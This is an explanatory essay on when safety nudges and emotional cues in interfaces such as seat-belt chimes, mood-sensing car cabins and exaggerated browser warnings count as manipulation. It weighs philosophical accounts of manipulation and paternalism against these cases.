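# Persuasion, nudging and emotional influence in safety-critical interfaces: when influence for safety becomes manipulation

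## What are nudges, persuasive technology and safety-critical interfaces?

Engineers build many machines to influence the people who use them. A car chimes at an unbelted driver, an infusion pump sounds an alarm when its line blocks, a cockpit system calls out "pull up" when the ground is too close, and a browser puts a red page between the user and a suspect site. Designers choose the sound, wording, colour and delay, and each choice makes one response more likely than another. Few people object, since the aim is to keep someone alive or out of trouble. But the same techniques also sell people things they do not want, and a designer who learns to frighten users into safety can use that skill for other purposes. Deciding when influence for safety becomes manipulation requires terms from three fields. "Persuasive technology" comes from the study of how people use computers, "nudge" from behavioural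 economics, and "safety-critical interface" from engineering.

### Persuasive technology

The study of persuasive technology began in the late 1990s with B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as an attempt to "shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". An attempt requires intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg held that machines have no intentions either, so a computer is persuasive only when a person intends it to influence someone. That person may be the designer, or someone who gives the device to another person in the hope of changing them, such as a mother who buys her son an electronic organiser. It may also be the user, who gets a calorie counter to change her own eating.

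It matters whose purpose is behind a safety device. One of Fogg's examples was a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a preset zone. A runner who buys one and sets the zone has in effect asked for the alarm. Almost nobody asks for a seat-belt chime, which comes with the car and reflects the purpose of the manufacturer and the regulator.

In his book *Persuasive Technology* (2003), Fogg shortened the definition to any interactive computing system "designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". He added that persuasion excludes both coercion and deception. Some students he sent to find persuasion on the web came back with banner advertisements that reported false emergencies, such as pornography downloading to the computer. Fogg answered that the advertisements might well change what people did, but only by deceiving them. In the common, looser sense,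 persuasive technology is technology designed to change what its users believe or do, without coercion. Whether to call a deceptive device bad persuasive technology or not persuasive technology at all is mostly a matter of labels.

Fogg also sorted computers by role. As a tool, a computer makes an action easier or supplies information for a decision. As a medium, it provides an experience, which can be as simple as a sensation. People respond to it as a social actor when it has a voice, a face or manners. A warning light and a talking car therefore influence the driver in different ways, even when both are meant to slow the driver down.

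### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the word "nudge" famous with their 2008 book of that name. They call the setting in which people choose "choice architecture", such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria or a pre-ticked box on a form. They define a nudge as any aspect of that setting that alters behaviour predictably without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives (quoted in Hansen and Jespersen, *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, 2013). They add that a mere nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid" (also quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism*, 2016).

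*Nudging* (Sunstein, 2014) contrasts nudges with mandates, bans and financial incentives. One of its examples is satellite navigation, which steers drivers but leaves them free to take another road. Text message reminders, graphic warnings on cigarettes and the default settings on a phone are also nudges. Thaler and Sunstein call their programme libertarian paternalism. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, which in this case is meant to be good by their own judgement. "Libertarian" refers to the promise that people can still choose otherwise.

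Hansen and Jespersen note that, taken literally, the definition would count a 10,000-volt shock as a nudge, because a shock costs its victim no money. They prefer the version by the philosophers Hausman and Welch, which also excludes anything that makes an alternative appreciably more costly in time, trouble or social sanctions. The time and trouble criteria matter a good deal for devices that use audible alerts.

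Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging partly by arguing that it is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some dish first. Hansen and Jespersen reply that arranging the dishes to change what people eat is a deliberate intervention, with responsibilities that an accidental order does not carry. Both points apply to interfaces. A warning light must have some colour, and an engineer who chooses red to influence the user is intervening deliberately.

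### Safety-critical interfaces

In *Safety Critical Systems*, the computer scientist John Knight counts a system as safety-critical if its failure could kill people or significantly damage property or the environment. His examples include medical devices, aircraft flight control and nuclear systems. He adds that the term increasingly applies to ordinary information systems, because their failure can now cause financial losses and sometimes deaths.

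People can also suffer such losses while the system behind the interface works perfectly. For example, a pump may deliver exactly the dose that a nurse mistyped. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore looks at what the user has to do. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the agency calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, would or could seriously harm the patient or the user. FDA staff presenting newer guidance have asked manufacturers to list every user task and identify the critical ones. If this idea is extended beyond medicine, a safety-critical interface can be defined as the part of a system through which a person acts or receives a warning, where a wrong action can injure or kill someone or cause other grave loss.

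Safety-critical interfaces in a car include the pedals, the belt reminder and a display that recommends a lane change. In an operating theatre, they include the ports on the anaesthetic machine. Airliners have a stick shaker, which rattles the pilot's control column when the wing is close to stalling. In computer security, the interface may be just the prompt that appears before a user opens an attachment, and the serious harm may be the loss of a hospital's records.

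The FDA separates mistakes from "abnormal use", meaning deliberate recklessness or sabotage that no reasonable interface design could control. Safety engineers have mostly worked on mistakes. Persuasion is aimed at cases between the two, in which people know about the danger but act unsafely anyway out of habit, hurry or irritation. A seat belt chime, for example, reaches both drivers who forget the belt and drivers who dislike it, but only those who forgot are likely to welcome the reminder.

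### Persuading, nudging, deceiving, coercing

A car can influence its driver in several ways when the road may be icy. Rational persuasion gives her true and relevant reasons and leaves her to weigh them, as when a display shows the road temperature. Nudging predictably changes her behaviour by changing how the options appear to her, while leaving them all open and easy to choose. The display might, for example, turn blue and blink when the temperature drops below freezing. Deception gives her a false belief, for instance if the manufacturer has set the reading five degrees too low. Coercion uses force or threat to leave her no acceptable alternative. A governor that holds the car at 50 km/h whatever she does comes close to coercion.

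Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that goes wrong in some way, but philosophers disagree about how it goes wrong. The blinking display shows why the question is hard. It gives the driver a reason to slow down and also makes her slightly nervous, and nobody can tell from the dashboard alone which of the two made her do it.

### Automatic or reflective, transparent or not

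Hansen and Jespersen, writing about public policy, offer two distinctions that make the term "nudge" more precise. They start from psychologists' contrast between fast, effortless automatic thinking and slow, deliberate reflective thinking. Every nudge works on automatic processes, and some involve only those processes. For example, when the side-lines of a road close in, an experienced driver brakes before thinking about it. Other nudges use the automatic response to draw a person's attention to something, and the person then makes a choice. The words "look right", painted on London streets, catch the eye of visitors, who can then look or not.

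The other distinction is whether a nudge is transparent, meaning that one could reasonably expect the person to work out its purpose and how it works from the nudge itself. Publishing the policy somewhere else is not enough. Thaler and Sunstein themselves doubt that advance disclosure would make subliminal advertising acceptable, because people cannot see it and so cannot monitor it.

| | Transparent | Not transparent |
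|---|---|---|
| Prompts a reflective choice | Seat-belt alarms | Clever framing of the risks of two medical treatments |
| Changes automatic behaviour | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a cafeteria, so that people eat less |

Two uses of road paint show how small the difference between a transparent and a non-transparent nudge can be. In 2006 Chicago painted white lines across Lake Shore Drive ahead of a dangerous curve. The lines get closer together near the curve, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they brake. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) reports 36% fewer crashes in the next six months than in the same months a year earlier. The figure covers one stretch of road with no comparison road, so weather or traffic may explain part of the drop. Philadelphia painted illusory speed bumps along half a mile of street, and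 Hansen and Jespersen write that the average speed fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month. Both cities used optical illusions, but Hansen and Jespersen class the Chicago lines as non-transparent and the Philadelphia bumps as transparent, because drivers who have just crossed a flat speed bump know how the city tricked them. Those drivers may also learn to ignore speed bumps, including real ones.

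Hansen and Jespersen argue that a transparent nudge is not manipulation in the sense that worries critics, which is underhand or deceptive influence. They still hold whoever chose to play the boarding music responsible for its effect, because a passenger can recognise its purpose and relax anyway. According to the review *Transparency and nudging*, critics of non-transparent nudges have worried about the chooser's autonomy and democratic scrutiny, while others have doubted whether common nudges still work on people who know about them.

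Hansen and Jespersen concede that some nudges are hard to classify. Safety devices are among the harder ones because their classification changes as people get used to them. A seat belt alarm prompts a decision on the first drive in a new car, but by the thousandth drive the driver reaches for the buckle automatically.

### From informing to blocking

The table lists ways a designer can try to make behaviour safer, roughly from weakest to strongest. Emotional cues, in the fifth row, are sounds, lights, voices, faces or messages meant to change how users feel and so how they act.

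| Means | Example | What it takes to go against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A speedometer | Nothing |
| Alert | A light that flashes when fuel is low | Ignoring the light |
| Add friction | A prompt that interrupts the user before an attachment opens | One more click |
| Set a default | Headlights that come on by themselves | Turning a switch |
| Use an emotional cue | The calm recorded voice of a public defibrillator | Noticing the feeling and discounting it |
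| Impose a cost | An accelerator pedal that stiffens under a heavy foot | Effort, for as long as the driver persists |
| Block | Anaesthetic hoses with connectors that fit only the right port | Altering the equipment |

Most of these examples come from Thaler, Sunstein and Balz. Nissan developed the stiffening pedal to save fuel, but the same mechanism would work just as well against speeding. Of the methods listed, only a block, such as the connectors, can make an error physically impossible. In one study of anaesthesia, human error accounted for 82% of critical incidents, and a common error was to attach a hose to the wrong port, which gave the patient the wrong drug. Giving each drug its own connector ruled out that mistake. Engineers use the term interlock for a block that lifts as soon as a safety condition is met.

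Friction and cost are easy to confuse. Friction is a one-time obstacle that makes the user think again, while a cost lasts as long as she goes on, and either wears her down or makes the unsafe option not worth having. Friction also becomes less effective with repetition. Thaler and his co-authors observe that users who see the attachment prompt too often begin to click "yes" without thinking.

This order is only rough. Lawn mowers have a "dead man switch" that stops the blades when the user lets go of the handle. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz class it as a default, although users can't easily choose to keep the blades turning. An emotional cue may be gentler than a default and still harder to resist, because the user can feel its effect before noticing its source. One way to measure the whole scale is by how much control passes from the person to the machine. Andreas Spahn used this as the main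 variable for vehicle-simulator experiments in *Persuasive technology and social values*, a Dutch research project of 2009 to 2013 on technology that informs, gives feedback and takes over actions.

Interventions stop being nudges somewhere around the cost row. A speedometer clearly respects the driver's freedom, and a block is clearly not a nudge. Whether an intervention between the two counts as a nudge depends on how much trouble a nudge may cause the driver.

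### What is special about safety

Much of the literature on nudges concerns pensions, food and organ donation, where people have time to decide, but drivers and pilots may have only seconds. In *The Use of Persuasive In-Car Technology to Persuade Drivers*, Van Gent, Farah and colleagues (2017) say that a persuasive system in a car must not make the driving itself less safe. Driving is mainly a visual task, and even a simple extra visual task can interfere with it when the driver's load is already high. They therefore favour requests that a driver can meet with practised skills or learned rules, such as slowing down or changing lane, over ones that require fresh thinking, such as taking a new route along busy, unknown roads. Arguments are poorly suited to someone driving at 120 km/h, but a manufacturer can present them earlier, while the car is parked and the buyer is choosing settings.

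Many users are also in no state to choose well. A safety device has to work for a driver who is drunk or half asleep, a pilot short of oxygen, or a patient in pain. This makes it harder to justify influence by what people want in their own judgement, because a drunk person's judgement will be different when he is sober. Fear alone can impair judgement. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz report that most patients with prostate cancer choose a treatment in the same meeting at which they learn of the disease, and that the choice depends strongly on which kind of specialist they are seeing.

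Interfering with a person's actions to protect that person needs a different justification from interfering to protect others, and only the first is paternalism. Someone who eats badly mostly harms himself, while an anaesthetist who mixes up two hoses harms the patient. A drunk driver may kill himself, his passenger or a stranger.

People have time to correct mistakes with their pensions. Thaler and his co-authors call feedback the best way to help people perform better, but people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. This strengthens the case for influencing people in safety-critical settings, but it also makes bad influence more dangerous. Van Gent and colleagues point out that a driver who trusts a lane-change system too much may move over without checking whether the lane is clear.

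### The belt chime, the calming cabin and the inflated warning

Three cases are hard to classify with these terms. The first is the seat-belt chime, which sounds when a driver sets off without a belt and continues until the driver fastens it. It conceals nothing, and Hansen and Jespersen list seat-belt alarms among the transparent nudges that prompt a choice. It is less clearly a nudge under Hausman and Welch's definition. A chime that stops after ten seconds is a reminder. If it never stops, the driver can still go unbelted but has to put up with the noise for all of an hour-long drive, which looks much like the added trouble their definition rules out. Going unbelted mainly endangers the driver, but it can also endanger others.

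In the calming cabin, a camera films the driver's face and software infers that the driver is angry. The car then changes the cabin light and gives its voice a gentler tone, without telling the driver. The boarding music also soothes people who have not asked for it, but passengers easily recognise what it is for. The driver may notice the light and take it for styling, and cannot easily connect it with his own face. This makes it a hidden influence, meaning that its target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. It acts on automatic behaviour and, unlike music for a whole aircraft, responds to one person's mood at one moment. An angry driver is also a danger to other people.

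An inflated warning overstates a danger to get compliance. For example, a browser page might announce that a site will steal the user's passwords when the browser's maker knows that most visitors to such sites come to no harm. The user can see that the warning is meant to turn him back, but not that it exaggerates the risk. It engages his reflective judgement but gives him false information to reason from. Clever framing of medical risks also distorts people's reasoning, though every word of it can be true. Designers inflate warnings because users ignore honest ones, and Sunstein grants that people often discount a warning by assuming they will be fine. He also cites research showing that they do this far less when the warning includes concrete steps for reducing the risk. By Fogg's definitions, an inflated warning is deception, like the banner advertisements his students brought him, although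 its designer may gain nothing from the lie and the user who believes it may be safer.

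## What makes an influence manipulative?

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of reasons and will not use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, make her feel guilty about it, nag her, threaten to sulk, or find something in the plan that frightens her and play on that fear. People call all of these tactics manipulation. But charm, nagging and exaggeration have little in common, so it is hard to identify a fault that all the tactics share.

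Noggle calls the question of what makes an influence manipulative the identification question, and separates it from the evaluation question of whether and why manipulation is immoral. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) also defines the word before judging the act, since a person might manipulate his wife to spare her a serious health risk. Jongepier and Klenk, in *Online manipulation* (2022), report another argument for this order from the philosopher Allen Wood. If "manipulation" just meant bad influence, saying that social media manipulate their users would not explain what is bad about them. A useful definition therefore has to name some feature of the influence itself.

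### Bypassing reason

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, rejects what he calls the dominant view, that manipulation occurs only if someone intentionally "bypasses or subverts" another person's rational capacities. An influence bypasses these capacities if it changes what people do without engaging their thinking, and subverts them if it engages their thinking but makes it go wrong. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) shows that this formula fits cases as varied as whispering messages to someone who is falling asleep, naming a high price so that the buyer offers more, and passing off a correlation as a cause.

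The clearest case of manipulation is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, in which a message that nobody notices gets the audience to buy a Coke. Noggle thinks the technique is much weaker than its reputation, but if it did work that way, almost everyone would call it manipulation.

It is unclear how literally to take "bypass". A literal reading excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya goes on thinking while he charms or nags her. But if the word covers any influence that is not an argument, the definition includes far too much. Cohen points out that people smile at a clerk to get better service and dress up for job interviews, and few would call either manipulative. Safety campaigns that show graphic pictures of what happens to people who text while driving may teach viewers nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative either. One could answer that fear of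 a real danger is rational, but then one needs to know which appeals to emotion are rational, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to settle.

Gorin's own objection is that a manipulator can rely on good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an earlier version of the article, retells his example. James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques would see no point in living if God did not exist. James therefore gives him rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. Jacques reasons correctly at every step, and James's plan depends on his doing so.

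More recent versions of the view drop the idea of bypassing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons to make the person fall short, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The second case matters for safety devices, since a driver who buckles up only to stop the noise is doing the right thing for a poor reason. On Renzo's account, whether the carmaker manipulates him depends on whether it was trying to bring that about. Jason Hanna's version covers only non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse, and a car that calms an angry driver may well improve his.

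All these versions leave open which reasons count. A driver who hates seat belts has a reason not to wear one if reasons depend on his preferences, but hardly any reason if they depend on his health.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by finding and exploiting weak points in how they decide. The influence is covert if, as with the calming cabin, targets would not easily find it even if they tried to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion is open by comparison, and so is coercion, as when a robber wants his victim to know about the gun.

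This account explains why people feel played when they discover they were manipulated, because they learn that they did not understand their own motives. It also fits the mental shortcuts that behavioural economists study, because these work quickly and mostly outside awareness. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case. If someone gets his partner to clean the house by lying that her mother is coming to visit, her decision is rational, but the real influence on it is hidden from her.

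Nagging and guilt trips are familiar forms of manipulation, and they are the main counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing and what he wants. Most people who are guilt-tripped also know what the other person wants.

Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one. Once the target sees through it, she can take it into account like any other influence on her. People may still call someone who keeps trying this manipulative, but he has not manipulated anyone. The reply is convincing for clumsy guilt trips but much less so for nagging, because a nagging teenager is not trying to hide anything. It is also doubtful that understanding the influence is enough to resist it here, since parents who know exactly what is going on still give in on the tenth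 evening.

Another repair is to require that the intention be hidden rather than the influence. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to deny their real intentions. But the teenager doesn't hide his intention, since he says every day that he wants a phone.

### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone else's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. This definition does not depend on what the target notices. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short when too much of it goes to something that matters little for the choice. The model is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who gives Othello a false belief about his wife and an unjustified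 jealousy, both of which Othello acts on.

On Noggle's account, the relevant standards are the manipulator's own. Lying works the same way, since someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken, not lying. Others, including Hanna, think the target's mental state must actually be faulty. The two accounts differ on a browser maker that sincerely overestimates how dangerous a site is. For Noggle it is only wrong about the risk, but for Hanna it may be manipulating its users without knowing it.

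Claudia Mills has a narrower version, in which manipulators offer reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds the condition that the influence must make the target fall short in ways that typically, or in the present context probably, go against her self-interest. This condition matters a great deal for safety because it would exclude most protective trickery from the definition, but it seems to go too far. If Barnhill were right, anyone could defend a paternalistic nudge against the charge of manipulation just by showing that it benefits people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes that pointing to the benefit does not settle that debate, and most people find it plausible that one can manipulate a person for her own good.

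Charm and peer pressure are hard to explain as trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. Taylor abhors drinking but joins in to keep his room. His belief that he needs to join in may be true, and his worry about losing the room suits the situation, so his housemates have not caused a faulty mental state in him. Charm can also work without causing one. When Irving charms Tonya, he may really be delightful, and her wish to please him may be a fitting response.

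Klenk also uses the cafeteria example to argue against this view. A school manager puts the salad where students are likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad, but he isn't trying to get them to choose it for bad reasons. If he manipulates them, he does so without intending any fault in their thinking.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of pressure in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Manipulation, in cases like this, is pressure that makes refusing harder without amounting to coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that pressure becomes coercion when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it.

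The pressure account easily covers nagging, sulking and peer pressure, but not Iago, who deceives Othello without pressing him. This is no objection to Faden, Beauchamp and King, who never claimed that all manipulation is pressure. They also count deception and seduction, and they think some manipulation controls people as much as coercion does and some as little as persuasion. So non-coercive pressure may be enough to make an influence manipulative, but it isn't required.

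A parking charge puts pressure on drivers to leave their cars at home, but few people would call it manipulative. Joel Rudinow, in one of the first philosophical papers on the subject (1978), argued that pressure is manipulative only when it is aimed at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. By that test, a car's warning chime at ordinary volume is probably not manipulative, since most drivers dislike the noise but can bear it. A carmaker that searched for the pitch drivers find hardest to bear would come closer to manipulating them.

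### Disregard for the target's reasons

Accounts of manipulation as trickery or pressure describe what a manipulator does to the target. Klenk looks instead at how the manipulator chose the method, and argues that manipulators do not care whether it reveals reasons. A method reveals reasons when it helps people see what they have reason to do, and do it for those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments can. A manipulator may use a method that reveals reasons, but only because it works, and would have used another just as readily. Klenk compares this indifference with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true.

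The account gives the same explanation for nagging, charm and the cafeteria. It also explains why people who sulk can be manipulative without planning anything. They want something badly and do not stop to think whether sulking gives anyone a reason.

Klenk's definition also suits the way companies design interfaces. Suppose a browser team tests five wordings of a warning page and ships the one that turns back the most users. The team does not want to mislead anyone, but it has not asked whether the winning text is accurate. This counts as manipulation under Klenk's definition but not under Noggle's 1996 definition, because the team did not mean users to believe anything false.

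Philosophers disagree about how much intention matters. Jongepier and Klenk report that nearly all accounts require it, and they cite Marcia Baron's example of someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without realising it. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that manipulation has to be deliberate. Kate Manne, however, thinks that people can manipulate unwittingly. If intention is necessary and machines have none, a car cannot manipulate its driver, and only the people who designed or ordered the feature can do so, through the car.

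The weakness of Klenk's account is its breadth. A job applicant picks a suit for its effect, without caring whether it reveals anything about how she works. On this account she seems to manipulate the interviewer, the same result that Cohen held against the bypassing view. Klenk accepts that lovers manipulate each other and parents manipulate their children all the time, but he denies that this is always wrong. His definition also depends on what people would have done in other circumstances. Two buildings might have identical fire bells, one installed by a manager who wanted people to understand the danger and the other by a manager who would have used any sound that emptied the rooms. By Klenk's definition, only the second manager would be manipulating the staff.

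### One definition, or none

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most of the familiar cases, but doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) tries to supply the common element with what he calls the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion in cases of trickery, and akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) in cases of pressure. A mother shows akrasia, for example, if she buys her child a phone because she cannot stand another evening of nagging, even though she still thinks it is a bad idea.

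Noggle's account depends on pressure always working in this way, which Cohen has questioned. Taylor's case gives grounds for doubt, because he may have weighed the cheap room against the drinking and reasonably decided that the room was worth it. If so, he made no mistake, and Noggle would have to say either that Taylor's housemates did not manipulate him or that his decision was weaker than it looks. Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing.

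Other philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Cohen argues in his 2025 book that manipulation is a cluster concept, with no feature that every case must have. On his account, we see an influence as manipulation when we see it as operating a person like a mechanism. This comparison fits better the more an influence acts on the target's mind, exploits her vulnerabilities, escapes her notice, has effects she does not want and departs from what people expect in the situation. There is therefore no sharp line between manipulation and innocent influence. Sunstein also doubts that one definition will cover every case, and he thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against manipulation.

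Manipulation can be studied even though the concept is vague. Jongepier and Klenk compare it to mountains, which geologists study without agreeing on where a hill becomes one. But if no single feature is common to all manipulative acts, no single ethical objection can apply to all of them. Barnhill recommends asking in each case which feature of the influence prompted the complaint, and whether influence of that kind is a problem.

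### Do nudges manipulate?

These definitions have had the most practical use in assessing nudges. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and there is some evidence that more patients agree when they hear about survival. Defenders of nudging argue, as they do about cafeterias, that the surgeon has to use one framing or the other, so choosing the better one on purpose cannot be manipulation.

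The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article answers the argument from unavoidability with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones, on his way to a job interview, is bound to bump into people, and he uses the opportunity to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. Hansen and Jespersen's distinction between accidental and deliberate arrangements leads to the same conclusion. The surgeon is not at fault merely because her words have an effect, but that does not make every effect she chooses to produce acceptable.

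Most philosophers who reject that argument do not think every nudge is manipulative. Susser and colleagues ask whether the nudge is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness in people's decisions or helps to correct one. Nutrition labels are neither hidden nor exploitative. They call putting healthy food at eye level "plausibly manipulative" because it is supposed to work without people noticing, but they add that it might still be justified.

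Yashar Saghai defines a nudge as an influence that works mainly by triggering quick, effortless thinking, keeps all the options open and is "substantially noncontrolling", meaning that the target can easily resist it (quoted in Parmer, 2023, *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*). An influence that people cannot easily resist is therefore not a nudge. Whether the belt chime is a nudge depends on how long the noise lasts, as it did under Hausman and Welch's definition.

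Parmer thinks we still need to work out what "noncontrolling" requires. Some critics say nudged people are not fully in control of their actions, because they are following mental shortcuts instead of deliberating. Parmer replies that these shortcuts can be good rules for people with little time and limited memory. One is to do nothing if you lack the information to choose well, which is why people tend to keep defaults. When an expert has set the default, someone who knows less often does well to keep it. Another shortcut is to take the first option that is good enough.

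Parmer concludes that a person can reason well while being nudged if the nudge meets three requirements. The mental shortcut it relies on must be a good rule for the situation. The person's own judgement must trigger the shortcut, as when she decides that an option is good enough. And seeing a reason to choose differently must be able to stop her from following it. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether such reasons do stop people.

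But Parmer thinks a nudge can meet all three requirements and still be manipulative. He imagines a grocer who puts high-margin snacks at the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, beside the tills. Shoppers see something good enough on the way in and take it. They have reasoned sensibly and could have kept looking, but the grocer has still steered them to the worse snack for his own profit. His plan depends on his customers' good sense, and it works better the less reason they see to override their first choice.

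A safety interface could do the same thing. Suppose a car correctly warns its driver that the brakes are worn and lists garages, with the manufacturer's own dealers at the top. The driver sensibly takes the first garage that is good enough. He can easily scroll down, but the manufacturer has used his prudence to bring in business. Parmer's argument is also a problem for the Mistake Account, because it is hard to say what mistake the driver has made. At most he has missed a better garage that he had no particular reason to look for.

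### Verdicts on the chime, the cabin and the warning

The verdicts in this table come from applying these philosophers' definitions to belt chimes, calming cabins and inflated browser warnings, cases that none of the philosophers was writing about. The verdicts on the chime assume that it sounds until the driver buckles up.

| Account | Belt chime | Calming cabin | Inflated warning |
|---|---|---|---|
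| Bypassing or subverting reason | No. The driver knows what will stop the noise, and decides. | Yes. Light and tone change his mood without any input from his thinking. | Yes. The user reasons, but from a false premise. |
| Hidden influence | No. The driver can hear it and knows what it is for. | Probably. He cannot easily connect the light with his own face, though the maker could say that it corrects a weakness. | Yes. The page is in plain view, but the exaggeration is not. |
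| Trickery | No. The danger it points to is real. | Only if the maker thinks that calm does not suit the situation. | Yes. The maker wants the user to believe something it knows to be false. |
| Trickery against the target's interest | No. The danger is real and the belt is good for him. | No, as a rule. Calmer driving is in his interest. | Doubtful. The belief is false but may protect the user. |
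| Pressure | Yes. The noise is a cost of refusing that falls short of force. | No. Staying angry costs him nothing extra. | No. The page predicts a loss but does not impose one. |
| Disregard for reasons | Depends on whether the maker would have been as happy with a sound that reminded nobody of the danger. | Probably. A soft light reveals no reason to drive gently. | Yes. The maker chose the wording for its effect and passed over a true one. |
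| Mistake | Only if he buckles up against his own better judgement. | Only if calm is the wrong response. | Yes. The user acts on a false belief. |

The accounts differ because each starts from different examples. Philosophers who have subliminal messages in mind ask what the target can notice or think about, those who begin with Iago ask what state the target ends up in, and those who start from the doctor and his reluctant patient ask how burdensome it is to refuse. Safety devices usually share only one or two features with these examples, so the verdicts on them differ widely.

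The inflated warning comes closest to being condemned by every account. The pressure account does not cover it, but that account was not meant to deal with false statements. Sunstein would probably call the warning a lie and discuss it separately from manipulation, but his objection would be much the same. Makers can also mislead without lying. A page that says "criminals use sites like this to steal passwords" may be true and still leave the user expecting a theft that almost never happens. Sunstein's example of such deception is an airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" and leaves out the extra fees.

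Only Barnhill's condition gives real reason to doubt that the warning is manipulative, since the false belief may keep the user out of trouble. Cohen describes a similar case, in which people set their alarm clocks ten minutes fast to hurry themselves out of bed, and he counts this as manipulation too. But these people set the clocks themselves and could set them back, while the browser's user did not ask for an exaggerated warning.

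Disagreement over the calming cabin is deeper, because a change that removes one account's objection can leave another's in place. If the carmaker told the driver that the light softens whenever he looks angry, the influence would no longer be hidden, and the main objection of Susser and colleagues would disappear. Whether the cabin tricks him would still depend on whether calm is the right state for him. A driver who has just had a near miss may have good reason to be angry, though not to drive angrily, and people can disagree about whether the light is acting on his anger or on his driving.

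Klenk's account gives the carmaker a possible defence. Calm drivers may be better at noticing reasons to act, such as a lorry braking ahead. If the designers chose the light for that purpose, and would have dropped it if it had only made drivers docile, they were not indifferent to drivers' reasons. An outsider would find this hard to check. The company's test records would be better evidence than its brochure, since a team that measured only how smoothly people drove was probably not asking what they understood.

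Only the pressure account clearly counts the belt chime as manipulation, and even then not if the chime soon stops. If the noise were so loud that no reasonable person would drive with it, Kligman and Culver would call it coercion. That would put it in the same category as a law that fines people for going unbelted, which Sunstein also classes as coercion. Other chimes fall between these extremes, wearing a driver down without leaving him any worse informed. He knows what the noise is for and probably agrees that belts save lives, but may still resent it.

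## Does a safety purpose justify influence that would otherwise be wrong?

A carmaker could accept that its seat-belt chime is manipulation, as the pressure account implies, but defend it on the grounds that it saves lives. The question is then whether manipulating the driver is wrong all things considered. The strength of this defense depends on why manipulation is wrong and on whose life the chime protects.

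### How wrong is manipulation?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle tests views about when manipulation is wrong by changing the story of Irving and Tonya. Tonya is now a terrorist in custody who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing its location. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving must not do it, however many people the bomb would kill. Few philosophers accept that, just as few accept Kant's view that lying is always wrong.

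A milder view is that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but stronger reasons can outweigh it. On this view, Irving may manipulate Tonya into revealing the bomb's location to save the city, but he ought to learn it honestly if he can. Other philosophers think manipulation is only presumptively wrong, so that in some circumstances nothing counts against it. If the bomb threat is such a circumstance, Irving has no moral reason even to look for an honest method. Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two views, on which a feint in a football match is not wrong at all, while manipulation that does wrong someone may still be the lesser evil.

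If a safety purpose cancels the wrong of exaggeration, a browser team whose inflated warning works has no moral reason to change it. If the purpose only outweighs the wrong, the team still has a reason to drop the exaggeration once an honest warning works nearly as well. The second, pro tanto view seems more plausible for safety devices. A feint in football is innocent because the players have agreed to a game that includes feints, but browser users haven't agreed to be misled by warnings.

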